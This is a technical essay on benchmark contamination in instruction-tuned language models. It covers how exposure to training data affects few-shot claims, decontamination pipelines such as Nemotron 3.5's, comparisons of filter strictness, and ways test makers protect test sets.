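Some papers report a model's scores on tests it has trained on and disclose the exposure. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested six models, including FLAN-T5, on three multiple-choice tests. They state that FLAN-T5 had trained on two of them, OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA. FLAN-T5 had not trained on the third, MMLU.

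They tested whether accuracy improves when a prompt makes a model put more of its probability on the listed answers. For FLAN-T5, the two always rose together on all three tests (a rank correlation of 1.00). Because the pattern also holds on MMLU, the conclusion doesn't depend on the tests FLAN-T5 was trained on. Including at least one unseen test for every model is an easy way to guard against leakage.

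Other papers list what each model trained on. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, tested whether models can tell if a passage supports a statement, using ten existing datasets converted to that format. According to an appendix, FLAN-T5 had trained on BoolQ, ANLI and ECQA (explanations for commonsense questions), and a RoBERTa model and a model called Entailer had trained on some of the tests.

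The list is useful but omits RACE, another of the ten datasets that FLAN-T5 was trained on. Sanyal and colleagues then trained FLAN-T5 further on three of the datasets and reported separate averages for "seen" and "unseen" tests. By "unseen" they meant absent from their own fine-tuning, so they counted BoolQ as unseen even though their appendix lists it as FLAN-T5 training data.

They argue that the exposure isn't a serious problem for their fine-tuning, since they converted the datasets to a new format. The conversion probably reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because a BoolQ answer stays the same when the question becomes a statement. The original FLAN-T5 had its largest leads over GPT-3.5 on the three datasets they list, by 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02 in F1, although its average over all ten datasets was slightly lower. Three datasets are too few to show that exposure caused the larger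 leads, and on RACE the lead was only 0.01.

A stricter approach is to leave out releases that were exposed to the test tasks. When Iyer and colleagues compared OPT-IML with T0 on T0's held-out tests, they used a version of T0 trained on the original mixture, noting that T0+ and T0++ had trained on additional tasks. The models they compared had therefore seen about equally little of the tests. Leaving out only the exposed releases, rather than the whole model family, still lets the reader see how T0 performs.

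### A worked case: choosing demonstrations

Suppose a researcher has a new method for choosing which labelled examples to put in a prompt. The plan is to compare it with random choice on SST-2, RTE, BoolQ and AG News, using a base model (OPT), T0, FLAN-T5 and standard OPT-IML. The claim is that the method helps a model learn a new task from a few examples. The quantity to measure for each model and test is

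$$\Delta_k = A_k^{\text{method}} - A_k^{\text{random}}$$

where $A_k$ is accuracy with $k$ demonstrations. The table shows how to label the 16 cells.

| Model | SST-2 | RTE | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Few-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot |
| T0 | Source overlap | Held-out category | New dataset, familiar category | Supervised |
| FLAN-T5 | Supervised | Supervised | Supervised | Supervised |
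| OPT-IML | Supervised, very likely | Held-out category, unless e-SNLI was in the mixture | New dataset, familiar category | Supervised, probably |

The four OPT cells and the RTE cells for T0 and OPT-IML can support claims about new tasks. The OPT cells need a note that nobody has searched OPT's pretraining text for these tests. The BoolQ cells for T0 and OPT-IML can support only the weaker claim about a new dataset. T0's SST-2 cell can't support either claim, because SST-2 overlaps with Rotten Tomatoes.

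The supervised cells matter because exposure may not raise both terms of $\Delta_k$ equally. A model that has trained on thousands of AG News rows has little left to learn from the prompt, so $\Delta_k$ will probably be close to zero however good the method is. If it isn't, the method may be helping the model recall its training, which wouldn't help on a new task. Averaging FLAN-T5's four results into the headline number would make the method look worse or better for reasons unrelated to the claim.

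#### Which of the remaining cells are informative

A cell can be held out and still be uninformative. T0's accuracy on RTE drops sharply when the prompt contains demonstrations, so a positive $\Delta_k$ there might only mean that the method picks examples that reduce T0's accuracy less. That result belongs in the paper alongside T0's zero-shot score, but not in the average.

On RTE, with the prompts from OPT's developers, the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML did slightly better without demonstrations than with 32, so the choice of examples has little room to help. BoolQ is more promising because 32 demonstrations raised accuracy from 71.4% to 81.7% for OPT-IML and from 60.1% to 76.8% for OPT.

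The size of the test set also matters. A score of 80% has a standard error of about 2.4 points on RTE's validation split, which has 277 rows, and 0.7 points on BoolQ's, which has 3,270. A two-point improvement on RTE could easily be due to chance unless the researcher repeats the experiment with many pools of examples. Liu and colleagues drew five sets of examples for each dataset. Dubey repeated each comparison 20 to 100 times and recommends that few-shot benchmarks come with several training sets.

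A better design would keep OPT on all four tests and OPT-IML on RTE and BoolQ. SST-2 and AG News add little for the tuned models, and some of RAFT's tasks could replace them after a check of each model's training data. To include FLAN-T5, the researcher could use BIG-Bench Hard, because FLAN-T5's developers held it out and demonstrations help the model there. FLAN-T5's scores on the original four tests can go in a separate table headed "supervised", next to models fine-tuned on the same datasets.

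### A reporting checklist

- **Claim:** what the score is evidence for, and what has to be unseen for that to hold.
- **Model:** the exact release, such as T0 or T0++, and its base model.
- **Exposure:** a label for each pair of model and test, with the basis for it (a developer's list, a text search or an inference).
- **Gain:** accuracy with and without demonstrations, and the majority baseline.
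- **Prompt:** the template, the separators and how many demonstrations reached the model after any truncation.
- **Repeats:** how many sets of demonstrations the tester drew, and how much the scores varied.
- **Labels:** every labelled example that influenced a choice of prompt, setting or method.
- **Averages:** separate ones for few-shot and supervised results.

For FLAN-T5 on RTE, the exposure entry could read: "Exposure is supervised, because the Flan 2022 mixture includes RTE's training split, according to the developers' task counts. We did not search the mixture for validation rows."

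## Keeping test sets out of new training mixtures

Developers who are still assembling a training mixture can prevent most of the problems that testers of T0, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML have to work around. Teams still build mixtures from the same public collections. For example, the method that Chanda and colleagues published in November 2026 gave T0's collection 62% to 65% of the weight. Their pool of tasks also includes RTE and COPA twice, once through FLAN and once through SuperGLUE.

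### Tests first, then data

The cheapest time to protect a test is before training, because afterwards the developers can only retrain the model or give up the claim. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the tests, and write down what each one has to show.
2. For each test that has to support a few-shot claim, exclude its dataset by name from every collection. If the claim is about a new kind of task, exclude the whole category.
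3. Search every remaining source for the test's questions before mixing the sources together.
4. Remove the matching items, or the whole source if it has too many.
5. Publish the list of tests, the search method and the number of removals for each source.

T0's developers worked this way when they held out four categories and then trained on the rest.

The choice of tests in step 1 limits what the later steps can protect. The K2-Horizon team searched its training data for 208 benchmarks but, according to *K2-Horizon*, removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. This is a reasonable way to preserve data, but anyone who later tests the model on one of the other 190 can't assume that its questions are absent. The team removed 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and about two thirds of those documents came from four datasets. Because matching documents can be this concentrated,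 it is worth searching each source separately to find the ones that need a closer look.

If computing power is limited, the search should start with the data used last in training. The Olmo team concentrated on midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the search tool. Instruction tuning comes later still, so by the same reasoning its mixture needs at least as much care.

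Removing a whole dataset is sometimes simpler than searching it. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the developers of a medical model dropped all 434 rows of the MedExpQA dataset before matching individual items. The loss of data is small, and dropping a dataset by name also removes reworded questions that a text search would miss.

### The Nemotron 3.5 pipeline

NVIDIA published one of the most detailed public descriptions of this kind of filtering with its Nemotron 3.5 models, released in October 2026. Its developers checked their post-training data against 30 benchmarks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that they did this because leaked questions inflate scores and can make the final model worse, since developers use the same benchmarks to decide which version to keep.

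Each training example goes through four stages:

1. **Normalisation.** The pipeline keeps only the problem statement (the user's turn or the prompt) and strips wording that recurs across the dataset, such as template text.
2. **Candidate retrieval.** It compares the example with every benchmark question in two ways, by shared word sequences and by the similarity of their embeddings. For each question it shortlists the 20 examples with the highest combined score, plus the top two on each measure.
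3. **Verification.** If a shortlisted pair has an embedding similarity of at least 0.75 or a word overlap of at least 0.5, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads both texts, labels their relationship and rates its severity from 0 to 4.
4. **Removal.** The pipeline deletes the example if any of its pairs gets a contaminating label with a severity of 3 or 4.

The word overlap is the share of the benchmark question's n-grams that also occur in the training example:

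$$v(s, q) = \frac{|G_n(s) \cap G_n(q)|}{|G_n(q)|}$$

Here $s$ is the training example, $q$ is the benchmark question and $G_n$ is the set of n-grams in a text, with $n$ equal to 8 or 13. Suppose an RTE question has 40 words, 25 of them in the premise, and therefore 33 8-grams. A training example that copies only the premise shares 18 of them, so the overlap is 0.55 and the pair goes to the judge. An example that shares only a 13-word run has 6 of the 33 8-grams, an overlap of 0.18, and doesn't reach the judge unless its embedding is similar enough. OPT-IML's search would have counted that run as a match.

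The judge uses four labels for contamination: direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage (solving the training problem gives the benchmark's answer) and method leakage (the same method solves both problems, which differ only in surface details or numbers). The other two labels, for harmless cases, are no contamination and style overlap, where the texts share only a topic, domain or format.

The pipeline removed 20,671 examples, 14,793 from supervised fine-tuning data and 5,878 from reinforcement learning data. They made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6.0% of the total across the 30 benchmarks. The matches were spread very unevenly over 22 benchmarks, and the other eight, most of them recent, had none. MMLU-Pro accounts for 1,254 of the matched questions, and a quarter of the 500 maths problems in MATH-500 had a match. A low percentage of contaminated training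 data is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular test has leaked.

Some of the MATH-500 problems were in the training data in Chinese, and in some of these the answer was a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. An n-gram search would have missed them.

The check doesn't cover every test that NVIDIA's developers used. They report scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but it isn't among the 30 benchmarks. RTE, BoolQ and the original MMLU aren't either. A tester who wants to use Nemotron 3.5 in a few-shot experiment on any of these would have to run a separate search.

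### Testing the filter on planted questions

Nobody knows which examples in a real training set are contaminated, so NVIDIA's developers made 14,063 contaminated examples themselves. They took the questions from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks that an AI agent carries out in a computer's command line) and GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA), and changed each one in 13 ways at four strengths. The changes ranged from flipping upper and lower case to paraphrasing, translating and making the problem more abstract. A different model from the judge wrote the rewordings, so that the judge couldn't recognise its own style.

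The clean examples were 12,763 unmodified questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. The judge flagged only one of these, but caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions. With thresholds strict enough to flag no clean questions, word overlap alone caught 26.3% on Terminal-Bench and embedding similarity alone caught 61.2%.

The next table gives the share that at least one of the three methods caught, averaged over the four strengths:

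| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Buried among other questions | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrased | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translated | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Cut to its beginning | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Made more abstract | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Random words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Results for questions buried among others matter for instruction tuning because few-shot templates place each training row among demonstrations. The lowest figures probably understate the filter's quality, because some questions altered at the highest strengths can no longer be traced to their source but still count as misses.

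Finding leaks is harder in real data than in the experiment for two reasons. The full post-training set has about 23 million examples, so far more similar texts could push a leaked question off the shortlist than in the experiment. The experiment's clean examples also came from other benchmarks, whereas the hardest clean examples in a T0-style mixture would be training rows from the test's own dataset.

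### How strict should a filter be?

Removing more examples isn't always safer. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared eight removal rules on 16 open collections of maths problems for reinforcement learning, which together have 1,673,514 items. The test sets were six maths benchmarks, including GSM8K. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. The table shows each rule's results on 146 held-out pairs and the total it would remove.

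| Rule | Flagged pairs that were real overlap | Real overlap found | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or shared word sequences | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
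| Search followed by a language model's judgement | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

Xin also checked 59 sampled items that the 0.80 threshold would delete, and 52 had no real match in the tests. The judged rule deleted six sampled items, none clearly by mistake, but six is too few to say much about its error rate. The "real overlap found" column includes only overlap that the search had already flagged as a candidate, so the true shares may be lower for every rule.

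These results are a reason not to rely on embeddings alone. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used embedding similarity to find training items in Infinity Instruct, its open instruction collection, that were too close to benchmark questions. Whether that works depends almost entirely on the threshold. Xin had planned to choose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of flagged pairs were real overlap, but none of the five candidates reached 90%.

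It is also debatable which removals were mistakes. Xin's reviewers treated a problem with the same template but different numbers as legitimate training data, whereas the judge for Nemotron 3.5 could label such a problem as method leakage and delete it. Either choice is defensible for a maths course, where the aim is to practise a method. But the MuSR experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues showed that an item can distort a held-out score without being a copy. Some of the 52 "false" removals may therefore have been worth making, depending on what the developers wanted the score to measure.

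False matches are especially common in multilingual data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, shows that 60,367 of the 346,751 examples (17.41%) in one multilingual source of fine-tuning data were removed, and attributes most of those removals to false positives. Having a language model read the matches, as NVIDIA's developers did, might have saved many of those examples.

### Rules for whole datasets and whole tasks

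Tülu 3 also excluded whole training datasets if they overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any of its evaluations. If the overlap was only with a test used during development, and dropping the whole dataset would have hurt the model, the developers could delete just the matching items.

The 2% rule, like OPT-IML's 1% threshold, allows more leaked questions in larger test sets. Six matching rows from RTE's validation split are enough to exclude a dataset, but 65 from BoolQ's are not, so the rule needs an item-level search alongside it.

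Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, checked the full instructions of 1,535 training tasks they had generated for command-line AI agents against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. No training task shared a run of 13 words with a test item. For each group, they then selected the most similar pairs by several measures of wording, 190 in total, and had a language model read both texts in full. The model classified a pair as contaminated if one task was a copy or light paraphrase of the other, or if only the names had changed, but not if the tasks just shared tools, subject knowledge or common ways of working. It found no contaminated pairs, so Zou and colleagues kept all 1,535 tasks.

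This is convincing evidence for their data, since even the most similar pair had little wording in common. However, Zou and colleagues didn't test the method on planted copies. It would also work less well on a mixture with millions of rows, because it involves reviewing every pair with a long exact match but only about 20 of the other pairs per benchmark group.

### What the filters would do with a T0-style mixture

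Suppose a mixture contains RTE's 2,500 training rows in several templates, and RTE's validation split is one of the tests. The mixture should contain no validation rows, but one was included by accident through another collection.

| Rule | RTE's training rows | The leaked validation row |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3's 2% rule | Stay, unless many premises recur in the validation split | Stays, unless an item-level search also runs |
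| Embedding similarity | Mostly stay with a high threshold, and some go with a low one | Goes |
| Nemotron 3.5's pipeline | Stay, most likely as style overlap | Goes, if it reaches the judge |
| Zou and colleagues' task check | Stay, as the same kind of work | Goes, if its wording is long enough to match |
| Exclusion of RTE by name | Go | Stays, if its collection has another name |

The four filters search for copies of test items, and an ordinary training row isn't a copy. So a developer could run any of them on FLAN-T5's mixture, truthfully report that the data contains no RTE test questions, and still have a model whose RTE score is supervised accuracy. Only the last rule protects a few-shot claim about RTE, and it must be combined with one of the filters to catch stray copies of test items. The low-threshold embedding filter gives the worst result, because it removes an arbitrary part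 of the training split and leaves enough to teach the model the dataset's style.

Filters could also miss T0-style data in less obvious ways. The pipeline for Nemotron 3.5 compares only prompts, but FLAN's reversed templates put the film review in the answer, so an SST-2 test sentence could go undetected. Searching the prompt and the answer together would fix this.

If the limit of about 24 candidates per question applies to the whole mixture, RTE's training rows could also fill the shortlist and keep a paraphrased validation row from reaching the judge. Excluding RTE by name before the search prevents this too.

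For a developer who wants to hold inference out of the mixture built by Chanda and colleagues, the work would look like this:

1. Remove RTE from the FLAN, T0, GLUE and SuperGLUE parts of the pool.
2. Remove the other inference datasets, including MNLI, SNLI and ANLI, and any dataset of explanations built on them.
3. Decide whether to remove paraphrase datasets too, and record the decision.
4. Search the remaining prompts and answers for the test's premises and hypotheses.
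5. Have a person or a language model read the matches before deleting anything.

The published record should show each of these decisions. The pipeline behind *MeditronFO* logs the removed examples and the test questions they matched, and *MeditronFO* also gives the number of removals for each pair of training set and benchmark. For a few-shot test, the record needs one more column showing whether the test's training split and its category stayed in the training mixture. An entry for RTE might read: "Dataset excluded from all four collections. Category excluded, except paraphrase. Two more rows found by text search and removed."

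### What test makers can do

Not every developer will follow these steps, so the makers of a test have reasons to protect it themselves.

Encryption is the simplest protection. GPQA distributes its questions in a password-protected archive so that web crawlers won't pick up the text. Other benchmarks add a canary, a unique string that developers can search for to find and drop any document containing it. Both methods protect against accidental inclusion in training data, but fail once someone copies the decrypted questions elsewhere. A canary also disappears when a contributor turns the questions into a new dataset, much as contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions did with MMLU exams.

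Licence terms can forbid the use of test data in training. Users of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, have to agree not to share it outside a gated or private repository. Terms like these give careful developers a clear reason to leave the data out. They have little effect on someone who finds a copy without the terms, and test makers may have no practical way to discover a violation.

Keeping the test set private gives stronger protection. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) describes systems in which a trusted party runs the model on questions that the developer never receives. The paper cites a private counterpart of GSM8K on which some popular models' accuracy was up to 13% lower than on the public version. Differences in difficulty could explain part of this gap, but finding it required the private version.

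The main objection to private tests is that outsiders can't check the labels, look for ambiguous questions or find out whether the test overlaps with a public dataset. This is a serious loss for few-shot evaluation, since only someone who can read both texts can see source overlap. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that a central evaluator limits how often people can test and raises costs for developers of open models. Companies are often unwilling to hand over a model's weights, and if the evaluator sends the questions to the company's servers instead, the company receives the test. This problem doesn't affect T0, FLAN-T5 or OPT-IML, because anyone can download and run them locally.

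Hiding RTE's test labels involves a milder version of the trade-off, because researchers may choose an unprotected test over a protected one that is awkward to use.

#### Refreshed tests

A test maker can also keep replacing the questions. AntiLeakBench builds new questions from facts that changed after a model's training cutoff, and CoreEval updates existing datasets with current information. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that new questions soon end up in training data too, and that a changing test makes progress hard to track. If one model scores 70% on the January questions and another 73% on the June questions, the second model may be better or the June questions may be easier.

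A tester can estimate how much the difficulty changed by running older models such as T0 and OPT on both versions of the test set, since their weights are fixed. The estimate is rough, because the difficulty may change differently for stronger models, but it requires only the test runs.

A refreshed test guards against leakage only for models trained before its questions were released. LiveCodeBench regularly adds new problems, but NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 on 454 that were released between August 2024 and May 2025, more than a year before the model. Reports of few-shot results on refreshed tests should therefore give the questions' release dates alongside the model's training cutoff.

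#### Questions that a model can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a way to make public questions useless as training data. It relies on the fact that training on a question requires its tokens, whereas answering it requires only what the model computed while processing them: its cache (stored vectors for every token at every layer) and the second-to-last layer's output for the final token.

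The procedure would be:

1. The test makers run each question through a widely used "anchor" model.
2. They publish the cache and the final token's vector in place of the question, along with the correct answer in plain text.
3. A tester translates these numbers into the form that another model uses, with a mapping calculated from the two models' weights.
4. The model continues from the translated numbers, and the tester scores its answer as usual.

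Al-Lawati and colleagues require that nobody can recover the question from the encoded test with reasonable effort, that the model answers much as it would from the plain text, and that the encoded test works for different models.

Each requirement is still uncertain. Other researchers have reconstructed inputs from caches, although these attacks are much less effective against the attention designs common in recent models. The translation between models may add errors, and Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking for them by scoring existing benchmarks in both forms. The method also applies only to Transformers. Storage is the smallest problem, because compression could cut the cache for 100,000 tokens of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50 GB to about 350 MB.

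The format also seems unable to prevent deliberate training. Someone could treat the published cache as a fixed input and train the later computation to produce the published answer. This would be easy for RTE, where the answer is one word. The proposal therefore protects better against accidental collection than against a developer who wants a higher score.

Few-shot evaluation faces a further obstacle that Al-Lawati and colleagues don't discuss. Demonstrations come before the question and change the vectors that a model computes while reading it. The test makers would therefore have to choose the demonstrations, their order and the prompt wording before encoding, and testers couldn't change them. Testers could compare zero-shot and five-shot versions only if the makers published both, and they couldn't average over several templates or sets of demonstrations. T0 and FLAN-T5 would need a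 different format because they are encoder-decoder models.
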